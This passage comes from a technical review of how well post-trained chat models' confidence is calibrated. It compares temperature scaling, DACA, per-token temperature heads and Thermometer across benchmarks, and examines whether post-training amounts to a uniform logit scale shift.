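| Chat model | ECE before | ECE with DACA | ECE with labels |
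|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 23.68% | 8.60% | 9.75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.38% | 8.39% | 8.66% |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 16.20% | 9.47% | 8.59% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 12.87% | 7.84% | 8.36% |

DACA can outperform a temperature fitted to labels because each subject's validation set is small. For every question, the base model gives DACA a probability distribution over all the options, while a label gives only the correct one.

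Much of the error left in the table may be noise. MMLU has about 250 test questions per subject on average, or 25 per bin if they fill ten bins evenly. If a bin's true accuracy is 70%, the accuracy measured on 25 questions differs from the true accuracy by about 7 points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of several percent. On MedMCQA, a larger set of medical questions, DACA left less error: ECE fell from 21.8% to 3.9% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and from 26.6% to 1.7% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat.

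Luo and colleagues also used MedMCQA to test Llama-3.1-8B after three successive stages of post-training, using versions released by the research institute Ai2. DACA lowered the ECE from 14.9% to 4.6% after SFT, from 25.1% to 5.4% after DPO, and from 25.2% to 6.0% after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Temperature scaling corrected most of the miscalibration in all three versions. However, the reinforcement learning stage barely changed the ECE before scaling, so these results don't test the warning about more intensive reinforcement learning.

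The results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, are less encouraging. The models wrote answers and then judged whether those answers were correct, with the probability of "Yes" as the confidence. DACA cut Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's ECE from 31.0% to 5.2%, but left it at 17.0% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 25.4% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Even the 32B model's improvement is a doubtful success, because its Brier score (the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, 1 or 0) was 0.252 after correction, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The temperature had improved calibration mostly by removing what little information the confidence carried.

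### What the discarded questions imply

Step 3 is needed because post-training changes the model's answers, usually for the better. A strict scale shift would make the step unnecessary. A calibrated base model's average confidence equals its accuracy. If the base model gets 60% right and the chat model gets 70%, matching the chat model's average confidence to the base model's leaves the chat model underconfident by 10 percentage points.

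Discarding the disagreements doesn't always solve this. In the earlier example of 100 two-option questions, the chat model corrected 20 of the base model's 40 errors and had confidence 0.94 in every answer, where the base model had 0.6. DACA drops the 20 changed questions and fits the temperature on the other 80, where lowering 0.94 to 0.6 takes T ≈ 6.8. The chat model then has confidence 0.6 on all 100 questions but gets 80 right. Fitting with labels would have given T = 2.

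On MMLU, DACA did about as well as fitting the temperature with labels. This is consistent with post-training having mostly made the models more confident in answers the base models already preferred. That is roughly what a scale shift would look like in the logits of the answer letters, at least on questions where the base and post-trained models agree.

However, DACA also works with a base model unrelated to the chat model. Luo and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o on MedMCQA using base models from three other developers. Its ECE fell from 21.2% to 7.0% with Gemma-3-12B, to 7.8% with Qwen2.5-7B and to 8.0% with Llama-3-8B. Each of these temperatures measures how much more confident GPT-4o is than another, better calibrated model on questions where the two give the same answer, not the factor by which OpenAI's training multiplied the logits of GPT-4o's own base model. A temperature fitted with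 the chat model's own base model could improve calibration for the same reason.

### Newer and reasoning-trained models

Two studies from 2026 use one temperature across several datasets. *Safety-Flag* pools seven content-moderation benchmarks, fits one temperature per model on half the items and tests it on the other half. The fitted values range from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's value is high mainly because the model did little better than chance, classifying 53.6% of items correctly when harmful and harmless content were about equally common. At T = 9, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.56.

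Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, pooled questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and two science and general-knowledge benchmarks. Fitting a temperature on questions from the same pool reduced the ECE of four chat models from between 0.058 and 0.335 to between 0.022 and 0.059. A temperature fitted on a general instruction dataset raised the error for two of the four. Both studies report the main improvement on pooled questions, which can hide opposite errors in the separate datasets. The chat models they rescaled date from 2023 and 2024.

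For newer models the evidence is more indirect. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* found that Qwen2.5-72B started with lower ECE than Gemma-31B and responded less to temperature, so the correction needed differs between chat models. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) raised the sampling temperature of post-trained models to see whether this would restore the variety of solutions they had lost. The higher temperature never improved the success rate of single attempts, and gemma-4-31B-it hardly responded. But the experiment stopped at T = 1.3. If post-training had multiplied the logits by 2.5, dividing them by 1.3 would still leave them 1.9 times too large, so the weak response is compatible with a large scale shift.

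Raising the temperature can also make a model's free-form output invalid. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) used temperature as a baseline for making models' outputs follow a specified distribution. For most of the twelve models, the share of valid outputs held steady up to T = 1.5 and then collapsed. This is evidence against a strict scale shift with α = 2.5, because at T = 2 such a model would behave like its base model at a temperature of 0.8, which normally produces coherent text. The evidence isn't decisive, because the base model might also fail to give the requested kind of output. On ten of the twelve models, fine-tuning came closer to the target distributions than temperature scaling did, even when the best temperature for each prompt was chosen in hindsight.

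Once a model trained to reason before answering has written several paragraphs concluding that the answer is B, it will give the letter B a probability near 1, however doubtful the reasoning was. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) sampled 64 responses per question and found that confidence in the final decision varied little. A temperature fitted to the probability of that final letter would partly measure how reliably the model copies its own conclusion.

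Reinforcement learning raises confidence further. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with checkable answers raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and cut the variance from 0.006 to about 0.001. Temperature scaling may still be able to undo the loss of variance, because a scale shift also squeezes confidences together near 1. For example, two-option confidences split evenly between 0.80 and 0.96 have about the original mean and variance. Multiplying their logit margins by 2.3 gives a mean of 0.98 and a variance below 0.001, and T = 2.3 would reverse the change exactly.

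Reasoning training doesn't always increase overconfidence either. In *Safety-Flag*, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on another model's reasoning, had an ECE of 0.109 before any correction, against 0.368 for the ordinary chat version. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* argues that temperature can't repair models with extremely large logit margins, but offers no temperature sweep. OpenAI's interface for the reasoning model gpt-5.4-mini hides the answer probabilities, so outsiders can't fit a temperature to them.

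### Which hypothesis each study can test

Kadavath and colleagues come closest to testing whether overconfidence is uniform, since they use one temperature for three evaluations and check each separately. No study here fully tests for a strict scale shift, although DACA computes the answer-letter probabilities needed for such a test.

| Study | What shares a temperature | Where the error is measured | What the result can test |
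|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Three evaluations | On each evaluation | Uniform overconfidence, approximately |
| Bai and colleagues | No fit to correct answers | On one bias score | A strict scale shift, weakly |
| Meister and colleagues | One dataset with one steering method | On all datasets together | Whether separate temperatures can help |
| Luo and colleagues | One MMLU subject or one other dataset | On each subject, then averaged | A scale shift in the answer letters, where the models agree |
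| *Safety-Flag* | Seven benchmarks | On all seven together | Average overconfidence |
| Jin and colleagues | Four datasets | On all four together | Average overconfidence |

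## Whether the needed temperature varies by task and by token

If a chat model were equally overconfident everywhere, using more than one temperature would not improve its calibration. Using a different temperature for each token, task or question often calibrates a model better than a single temperature does, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on how researchers fitted the single temperature.

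### A temperature for each token

The method in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* attaches a small network, called a head, to a finished chat model. At each token it works as follows:

1. The chat model computes its last hidden state, the internal vector from which it calculates the logits for the next token.
2. The head takes this vector and the ones at earlier positions as input, and outputs one number, τ.
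3. The method multiplies all the logits at this position by e^τ, which is the same as dividing them by a temperature of e^−τ.

For example, τ = −0.7 gives T ≈ 2, and τ = 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged. The temperature can differ at every position, but it doesn't change how the tokens at each position are ranked.

The argument for such a head is that most tokens in a response have little to do with facts. In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a model can rightly be nearly certain of "of" and "is" without knowing anything about Australia, but it needs that knowledge to predict "Canberra". A single temperature is fitted mostly to the easy tokens because they outnumber the factual ones, so it can leave the factual tokens overconfident.

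The researchers fitted the head and a single temperature on a general set of instructions with GPT-4's responses, then tested both corrections on MMLU and on two sets of open questions, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. For open questions, they measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the response.

| Chat model | Benchmark | ECE uncorrected | ECE with one temperature | ECE with the head |
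|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
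| Qwen-7b-Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |

The head had a lower ECE than the single temperature in every row, usually by a wide margin. The closest result was for the 13B model on TriviaQA, where the single temperature had nearly as low an ECE and a better Brier score (0.185 against 0.200). The table is weaker evidence than it seems that chat models are more overconfident on some tokens than on others, because the two corrections differed in more than flexibility.

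### How much of the gain comes from varying the temperature

The researchers fitted the single temperature with cross-entropy but trained the head with a different loss, called selective smoothing. When the model's top token is correct, selective smoothing is ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by 1 − w, where w is a weight between 0 and 1. When the top token is wrong, the loss is

−(w / V) × Σ_i ln p_i

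where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. This is smallest when every token has the same probability, so it pushes the model towards complete uncertainty wherever it is wrong. The main results use w = 0.5.

In a separate experiment on MMLU with the 7B model, the choice of loss had a large effect. The head reached an ECE of 0.125 with selective smoothing and 0.226 with cross-entropy, while the single temperature, also fitted with cross-entropy, reached 0.270. Varying the temperature under the same loss therefore accounts for 0.044, or 30%, of the 0.145 gap between the single temperature and the head with selective smoothing. The other 0.101 appeared only when the researchers changed the loss. They didn't fit a single temperature with selective smoothing, so we can't tell how much of that 0.101 it could also have gained.

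It would probably have gained some of it. The cross-entropy for one token is

ln Σ_j exp(z_j / T) − z_correct / T

and selective smoothing with w = 0.5 is half of this, except that when the top token is wrong, the average logit of the whole vocabulary replaces z_correct. A correct token that narrowly missed first place might have a logit of 18 when the top token has 20 and the average is near 0. Replacing 18 with 0 makes low temperatures much more costly. As long as the correct tokens the model misses have above-average logits overall, a single temperature fitted with selective smoothing must be higher than one fitted with cross-entropy. The cross-entropy temperature left the 7B model overconfident by about 27 percentage points on MMLU, so a higher one would have helped, at least up to a point.

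Raising the weight w from 0.1 to 0.6 steadily lowered the head's ECE on MMLU from 0.197 to 0.113, as one would expect if much of the benefit came from lowering confidence in general. But on TriviaQA, w = 0.6 gave worse results than 0.5, which suggests that the two benchmarks needed different amounts of flattening even after the head had adapted to each token.

The choice of fitting data also matters. Shen and colleagues tested Llama-2-Chat 7B on MMLU too, fitting one temperature with cross-entropy on all the subjects except the one they were testing. This reduced the average ECE per subject from 0.260 to 0.119, about as low as the head's 0.125. Averaging over subjects is also stricter than pooling them, because opposite errors in two subjects can cancel in a pooled ECE. The comparison is rough because the uncorrected values differ between the studies. Still, one temperature fitted on exam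 questions seems to do about as much for this model on MMLU as the head did, although the head has the practical advantage of needing no exam questions.

The comparison also suggests that answer letters need a higher temperature than ordinary prose. A temperature fitted on general responses hardly helped on MMLU, while one fitted on multiple-choice answers removed more than half the error. Jin and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on general instruction data made calibration worse for two of four chat models, which also suggests that such temperatures transfer badly.

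These results do not prove that post-training sharpened the answer letters more than the prose. On the general responses, the "correct" token is whatever GPT-4 wrote, and the Llama base model might also fit GPT-4's prose best at a temperature other than 1.

The Brier scores are another check on what the head contributed. Miscalibration adds at least ECE² to the Brier score. For the 7B model on MMLU, one temperature gave a Brier score of 0.295 and an ECE of 0.270, so perfect recalibration would reduce the Brier score to at most 0.295 − 0.270² ≈ 0.222, slightly better than the head's 0.227. This recalibration replaces each confidence with the accuracy of all the answers that have that confidence, so it treats equally confident answers alike. A recalibrated single temperature also beats the head by this calculation in every other row of the table except Qwen on MMLU, making eight of nine. In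 those eight cases, the Brier scores are not evidence that the head could recognize which of two equally confident answers deserved more doubt.

### One temperature against the head on newer models

A later comparison, in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026), avoids the mismatch in losses and reaches the opposite result. The researchers let both methods use either cross-entropy or selective smoothing, with several values of w, and picked the best setting on validation questions. They also fitted both methods on about 60,000 questions from the dataset they later tested them on.

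They measured confidence over meanings instead of tokens. For each question, the chat model wrote ten responses, a second model grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and the largest group's share of the ten was the confidence. They also tried six other ways of scoring the groups. Their calibration error is like ECE, but every bin contains the same number of questions. TriviaQA and Natural Questions require the model to answer from memory, while SQuAD supplies a passage containing the answer.

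| Dataset | Chat model | Fitted temperature | Error with one temperature | Error with the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.26 | 0.049 | 0.084 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.80 | 0.080 | 0.204 |
| TriviaQA | Ministral-8B | 1.18 | 0.064 | 0.152 |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.00 | 0.057 | 0.149 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.41 | 0.155 | 0.315 |
| Natural Questions | Ministral-8B | 1.70 | 0.055 | 0.139 |
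| SQuAD | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.38 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| SQuAD | Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.75 | 0.058 | 0.056 |
| SQuAD | Ministral-8B | 1.09 | 0.104 | 0.112 |

(I have left out the uncorrected errors because the published rows for T = 1 and T = 0.5 look swapped: they show sharper sampling making overconfident models better calibrated.)

On the two datasets that test memory, the head's error was 1.7 to 2.6 times as large as the single temperature's. On SQuAD the two methods were close, and there was little to gain because the models answered about 95% of the questions correctly. For Qwen, the single temperature still separated right answers from wrong ones better. A score based on how widely the ten responses spread over different meanings had an AUROC of 0.780 with the single temperature and 0.579 with the head.

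Lamb and colleagues attribute the head's poor results to filler tokens. Stop words and punctuation are far more common than the words that carry an answer, so a head with millions of parameters can reduce its average loss by fitting temperatures closely to them. As evidence, they report that the head often reached a training loss near zero but did badly on the test questions, while the single temperature had a higher training loss but did better on them.

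The near-zero loss fits this explanation in one respect. If the model ranks another token above the correct one, no temperature can give the correct token more than half the probability, so its cross-entropy is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The average loss can therefore be near zero only if the model already ranked the correct token first at nearly every training position. But Lamb and colleagues don't compare the head's temperatures on filler and answer tokens, which would be a more direct test.

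The single temperature's success here doesn't show that overconfidence is uniform. If the filler-token explanation is right, the head reduced the loss on filler tokens by using temperatures different from those that suited the answers. A single temperature may also be harder to overfit.

### A temperature for each task

Lamb and colleagues also fit a separate temperature for each dataset. The fitted temperature for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.26 on TriviaQA and 2.00 on Natural Questions. With two options, a temperature of 1.26 would lower a confidence of 0.95 to 0.91, and a temperature of 2.00 would lower it to 0.81. They defend fitting each dataset separately as a light form of adapting a model to a task, and cite earlier evidence that language models need recalibration in new domains.

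Some of this variation comes from the fitting procedure. Lamb and colleagues chose the loss separately for each of their seven confidence measures, and for Llama on TriviaQA alone the resulting temperatures ranged from 1.21 to 1.63, so a difference like the one between 1.26 and 1.38 means little. But the fitting procedure can't easily explain why Natural Questions, on which all three models were least accurate, had the highest temperature in all 21 combinations of model and confidence measure.

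Shen and colleagues studied variation between tasks more directly with Thermometer, a method that predicts a temperature for a new task without using that task's correct answers. A small network takes the chat model's internal vector for each prompt and outputs a number, and the average of these numbers over the task's prompts is the task's temperature. They trained the network on other tasks with known answers by minimizing the cross-entropy at the predicted temperatures.

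They tested it on the 57 subjects of MMLU and on 23 tasks from BIG-bench, including logic puzzles, unit conversion and recognizing digits drawn with text characters. In a third test, on six reading-comprehension datasets known as MRQA, the model wrote an answer and then judged whether it was correct. They used both Llama-2-Chat and FLAN-T5-XL, an older model trained to follow instructions. The table gives the average ECE per task.

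| Model and benchmark | Uncorrected | One temperature from other tasks | Predicted for each task | Fitted on each task's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, MMLU | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, BIG-bench | 0.233 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, MRQA | 0.127 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, MMLU | 0.181 | 0.093 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, BIG-bench | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.043 |

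One shared temperature achieved between 48% and 77% of the reduction in ECE that separate temperatures did. So most of the correctable overconfidence was usually common to all the tasks, but a substantial part wasn't. Much of this difference would not have shown up in negative log-likelihood, the loss used for fitting. For Llama on MMLU, the shared temperature achieved 91% of the possible reduction in that loss, much as in the pooling example, but its average ECE was nearly twice that of the separate temperatures.

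The last column has an advantage because its temperatures were fitted to labelled answers from the task being tested. That advantage should be small, since each task has hundreds of questions and only one number is fitted. With few questions, fitting can be a disadvantage. On MMLU, a temperature fitted to fewer than about thirty labelled questions did worse than the one Thermometer predicted.

Shen and colleagues plot the 57 fitted MMLU temperatures but don't list them. In the plot, Thermometer's predictions follow the fitted values from subject to subject. This is better evidence of real variation than the spread alone, because fitted temperatures always scatter somewhat when each subject has a limited number of questions. A network that wasn't given a subject's answers can't predict that random scatter. For Llama on BIG-bench, the predictions were less accurate and calibrated the model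 no better than the shared temperature did.

Thermometer can also predict a temperature for each question instead of averaging over the task. This was slightly but consistently worse on MMLU. In a related test, estimating temperatures from one prompt at a time instead of 128 raised the average ECE only from 0.078 to 0.081, which is within the margin of error. So most of the variation the network could usefully predict was between subjects. Individual questions may still need different temperatures for reasons the network couldn't detect from the prompt.

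These results count against uniform overconfidence, but not necessarily against a strict scale shift. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Lamb and colleagues fitted temperatures to the base models, so the ratio T_chat / T_base is unknown for every one of these tasks.

### Comparing temperatures across studies

Other studies report a wide range of temperatures. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma 3 12B needed T = 3.3 on questions asking which of two numbers was a city's latitude. This would turn a confidence of 0.99 into 0.80. That temperature is higher than the 2.5 Kadavath and colleagues used and any in Lamb and colleagues' study. But the studies used different models as well as different tasks, so the comparison can't show whether one model needs several temperatures.

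The remaining ECE of 0.09 is more revealing. Kumaran and colleagues chose the temperature that minimized ECE itself, and they used 40,000 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain an error that large. No single temperature seems to have calibrated Gemma well, even on nearly identical questions. Without the same test on Gemma's base model, though, we can't tell whether post-training caused the problem. Kumaran and colleagues also used T = 3.3 in their other experiments, including four-option questions about obscure facts and mathematics. Gemma's confidences may be less well calibrated there, because temperatures varied so much between tasks in the other studies.

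The same model, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, needed temperatures between 1.26 and 2.00 in the main results from Lamb and colleagues, but 9.0 for content moderation in *Safety-Flag*. The exact ratio isn't meaningful, because Lamb and colleagues fitted the temperature to all the tokens of short answers, while *Safety-Flag* fitted it to classification labels. The gap does show how strongly accuracy affects the fitted temperature, since Llama was nearly guessing at moderation.

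### Matching a distribution instead of being right

Two studies from 2026 compare temperatures for a different purpose, to make a model's probabilities match a given distribution. In both, as in the work by Lamb and colleagues, "base" means the chat model before the researchers' own fine-tuning, not a model without post-training. None of these comparisons therefore shows how post-training changed a model.

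*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) used Llama-3.2 1B Instruct to predict how Americans answered 1,506 survey questions, mostly on politics and society. The paper measured error with the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that must move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one, weighted by how far it moves along the scale of answers. Confusing "a top priority" with "should not be done" therefore counts as a larger error than confusing it with "an important, but not a top priority".

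The average distance was 0.22 without correction, 0.17 with one temperature for all questions, and 0.11 with a separate temperature for each question. The shared temperature achieved a little under half of the improvement. But Jo chose each separate temperature using the real answers to that question, so it could hardly do worse than the shared one. Some of the variation in the best temperature also has causes other than uneven sharpening. If the model ranks the answers in the wrong order, temperature scaling can reduce the error only by flattening the probabilities, so the best temperature may be 10, the highest allowed. Fine-tuning the model on other survey questions gave a distance of 0.13 on new ones, nearly as low as with separate temperatures, without using the answers to the new questions.

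*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* asks models for random numbers from named distributions, such as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4. The researchers fine-tuned twelve chat models on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 others. One training method used the target probability of each possible next token, and another used numbers drawn from the target distribution. Both typically reduced the Wasserstein distance by a factor of two to four. The original chat model, run at the best temperature for each prompt as chosen in hindsight, beat both fine-tuned versions only for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in its family.

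Even a separate temperature for each prompt usually wasn't enough, so the errors must have involved more than the overall sharpness of the distribution. Changing the temperature can't make 4 more probable than 7 if the model already ranks 7 higher. Raising it to spread probability over valid numbers also raises the probability of unlikely tokens that aren't numbers.

Fine-tuning also changed confidence very unevenly across contexts. When the researchers asked Qwen3-14B to name a random city, animal or food, the average number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability rose from 3.5 to 536. Yet the model predicted ordinary text slightly better, with perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) falling from 9.77 to 9.54. A single temperature high enough to produce the first change would probably have made predictions of ordinary text much worse. Requests for randomness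 and ordinary text therefore seem to need very different corrections, but post-training isn't necessarily the reason. Base models are trained to predict text, which doesn't specifically teach them to draw fair random samples on request.

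## How chat models differ from their base models on the same text

Under a strict scale shift, a base model and its chat model would rank all next tokens in the same order given the same text. Developers have published both sets of weights for many models, so this is easy to check. The two rankings agree at most positions in the text, but they differ at far too many for the strict hypothesis to be true.

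### Ranking a chat model's tokens with its base model

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compare the two rankings in three steps:

1. The chat model answers a question, always choosing its most likely token.
2. At each position, the base model reads the question and the response so far, and ranks all possible next tokens.
3. The position counts as unshifted if the base model ranks the chat model's choice first, marginal if it ranks it second or third, and shifted if it ranks it lower.

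A comparison of Llama-2-7b and its chat version on 1,000 examples found that, on average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% marginal and 7.8% shifted. A strict scale shift would leave every position unshifted, but 22.3% were marginal or shifted. Because these differences cluster near the start of a response, a base model writing on its own would usually diverge from the chat model's response within a few words. Shifted tokens were about as rare in two other pairs, where the chat model had received only supervised fine-tuning.

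Most of the shifted tokens relate to style or safety, including "Thank", "Hello", "However", "Here", "sorry", "cannot" and the first part of "Remember", which often opens a closing reminder. Factual words mostly don't shift. In a response about a dog breed, the base model's top choices matched the chat model's for "Chihuahua" and for related facts such as the dog's weight and length. Lin and colleagues conclude that the chat model's knowledge comes from the base model, and that post-training mainly teaches it to write like an assistant.

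Some of the marginal positions may be near-ties. If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, a tiny disturbance is enough to swap them, so a scale shift with a little noise could explain the change. Shifted positions are harder to explain this way, because the base model ranked at least three tokens above the one the chat model chose. But at the start of a response, a base model may spread its probability over a dozen tokens, and the fourth may not be much less likely than the first, so the rank alone doesn't show how large a change in the logits was needed.

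### Fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, repeated the measurement after two kinds of training on reasoning problems, SFT and GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
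| Llama-2-7b to its chat version (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| SFT on reasoning problems (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO on reasoning problems (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

After SFT, the shifted words were often ones used to describe a task, such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid". After GRPO, they were more often words for calculation, such as "count", "sum" and "operation".

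The models that Zhang and colleagues call "base" had already been through instruction tuning, so the last two rows show only what further training added, not the full difference between a base model and a chat model. The SFT run also used five times the learning rate of the GRPO run and about 1,500 training steps, compared with 190 for GRPO, so some of the difference between the two rows may come from the amount of training rather than the type. Still, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found the same contrast in Qwen3-14B models trained on mathematics, where reinforcement learning changed the ranks of few tokens and SFT changed the ranks of many.

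*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compares two reinforcement-learned versions of Qwen2.5-32B with their true base model by running the base model on the versions' responses to competition mathematics problems. At each token, the difference between the two distributions was measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69. It was near zero at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. SFT on the same base model changed the distribution at far more positions.

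The few changes had a large effect on accuracy. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens during generation with ones sampled from the reinforcement-learned model progressively recovered that model's accuracy gains. Inserting a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the reinforcement-learned model's responses brought accuracy back down to the base level. A uniform change of scale wouldn't concentrate its effects on so few tokens, though sharpening does affect sampled text most where the base model was undecided.

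The team also found changes at positions where the base model had been confident. One of the two training methods often overrode these predictions, which can't have been near-ties between tokens. The next word alone also didn't determine how much the predictions changed. "The" was among the most common tokens at strongly changed positions, yet the two models barely differed at most of its occurrences.

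Even the direction of the change can vary. In a smaller Qwen model, the team compared two limits on how far each training step may raise a token's probability. At the strongly changed positions, the trained model was mostly confident under the stricter limit and less certain under the looser one. A scale shift with α above 1 can only make a distribution sharper, so one factor can't describe both kinds of training.

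Reinforcement learning can also move a model far from its base model's preferences. *Rebellious Student* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant designed to encourage exploration. GRPO left predictions at most token positions nearly unchanged. The variant changed many more, and its top-ranked token was often one to which the base model had assigned very low probability.

### What a scale shift could still explain

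These results rule out a strict scale shift over whole responses, but there could still be one at the positions where the top token stays the same. A shared top token is only weak evidence of such a shift, because token ranks don't show whether the scale changed by the same factor everywhere.

Low divergence also doesn't show whether training left most positions alone or rescaled all of them. Suppose a base model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and training multiplies its logits by 2.5. The probabilities become 0.59, 0.29, 0.10 and 0.02, which is a large change in confidence, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.03, well below the 0.1 threshold *Sparse but Critical* uses for strongly changed positions. If the base model already gives 0.99 to one of two tokens, the same multiplication produces a divergence of about 0.003. The unchanged positions in that study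 were mostly ones where the base model was already confident.

A better test would be to plot the two models' log-odds against each other at unshifted positions with at least two plausible tokens, and see whether the points fall on one line. None of these studies reports such a plot, although their model runs produced all the necessary data.

### How a few opening words narrow a response

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor to measure how narrow responses are. The branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token, so a value of 12 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens at every step. They sampled 50 responses per prompt from Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, on tasks ranging from exam questions to news and stories. The branching factor was typically two to five times lower in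 chat models than in base models. The gap could be much larger at the start of a response, such as 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the chat model.

In a rough calculation where candidate tokens are ranked by probability and each is 0.8 times as likely as the one before, the branching factor is about 12. Reducing it to 1.2 at the start of a response takes α ≈ 14. Reducing a branching factor of 3 to 1.5 later in the response takes only α ≈ 2.3, again assuming a constant ratio between successive probabilities. Real distributions are less regular, but a factor that suits the middle of a response is unlikely to suit its first words.

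Part of the narrowing may be unrelated to the size of the logits. When Yang and colleagues started a base model's response with a few words in the style of a chat model, such as "Sure", the model's branching factor also dropped quickly, even though its weights were unchanged and so nothing had multiplied its logits. They argue that post-training steers the model towards stylistic words, and that the base model was already confident about what follows them.

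Post-training changes a few early words, after which the two models mostly agree. This would fit the token ranks well. Comparing each model on its own responses can therefore exaggerate how much sharper the chat model is on any given text. Yang and colleagues also ran the chat models with their usual templates, so some of the initial gap may come from the prompt.

### Confident errors on factual questions

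Style words explain little about overconfidence in facts. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five base models and their chat versions on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. They measured each model's confidence in its greedy answer as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. In the table, near-certain answers are those with confidence of at least 0.95. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

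| Model pair | Accuracy, base → chat | Near-certain wrong answers, base → chat | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

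Rescaling the logits could produce the 10- to 35-fold rise in near-certain errors. On a question with two candidate answers, α = 2.7 turns a base confidence of 0.75 into 0.95. If the base model is calibrated, its answers with 0.75 confidence are wrong 25% of the time, and those with higher confidence are wrong less often. An α somewhat above 2.7 could therefore make a quarter of Mistral's near-certain answers wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, where 11% of near-certain answers are wrong, the minimum α is about 1.4.

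The main evidence against the hypothesis in this table is that accuracy falls by 8 to 11 percentage points. A strict scale shift would leave accuracy unchanged.

The paper contradicts itself about whether accuracy rises or falls after post-training. In the appendix's breakdown by dataset, it rises for every model listed. Mistral-7B goes from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. These figures and the paper's other accuracy figures can't describe the same answers. Near-certain errors rise by a factor of 10 to 35 in the appendix too, though the counts for individual models differ. Whichever version is right, at least a tenth of Mistral's answers must have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

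The prompts could explain some of the difference between the chat and base models. The base models' prompt had a short instruction and two worked examples, while the chat models' prompt had the instruction inside their chat template and no examples. To check the prompt's effect, Huang and colleagues also gave three chat models a bare prompt with no template. These counts of near-certain errors match the appendix, not the main results.

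| Model | Base | Chat with template | Chat with bare prompt | Share of the increase that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

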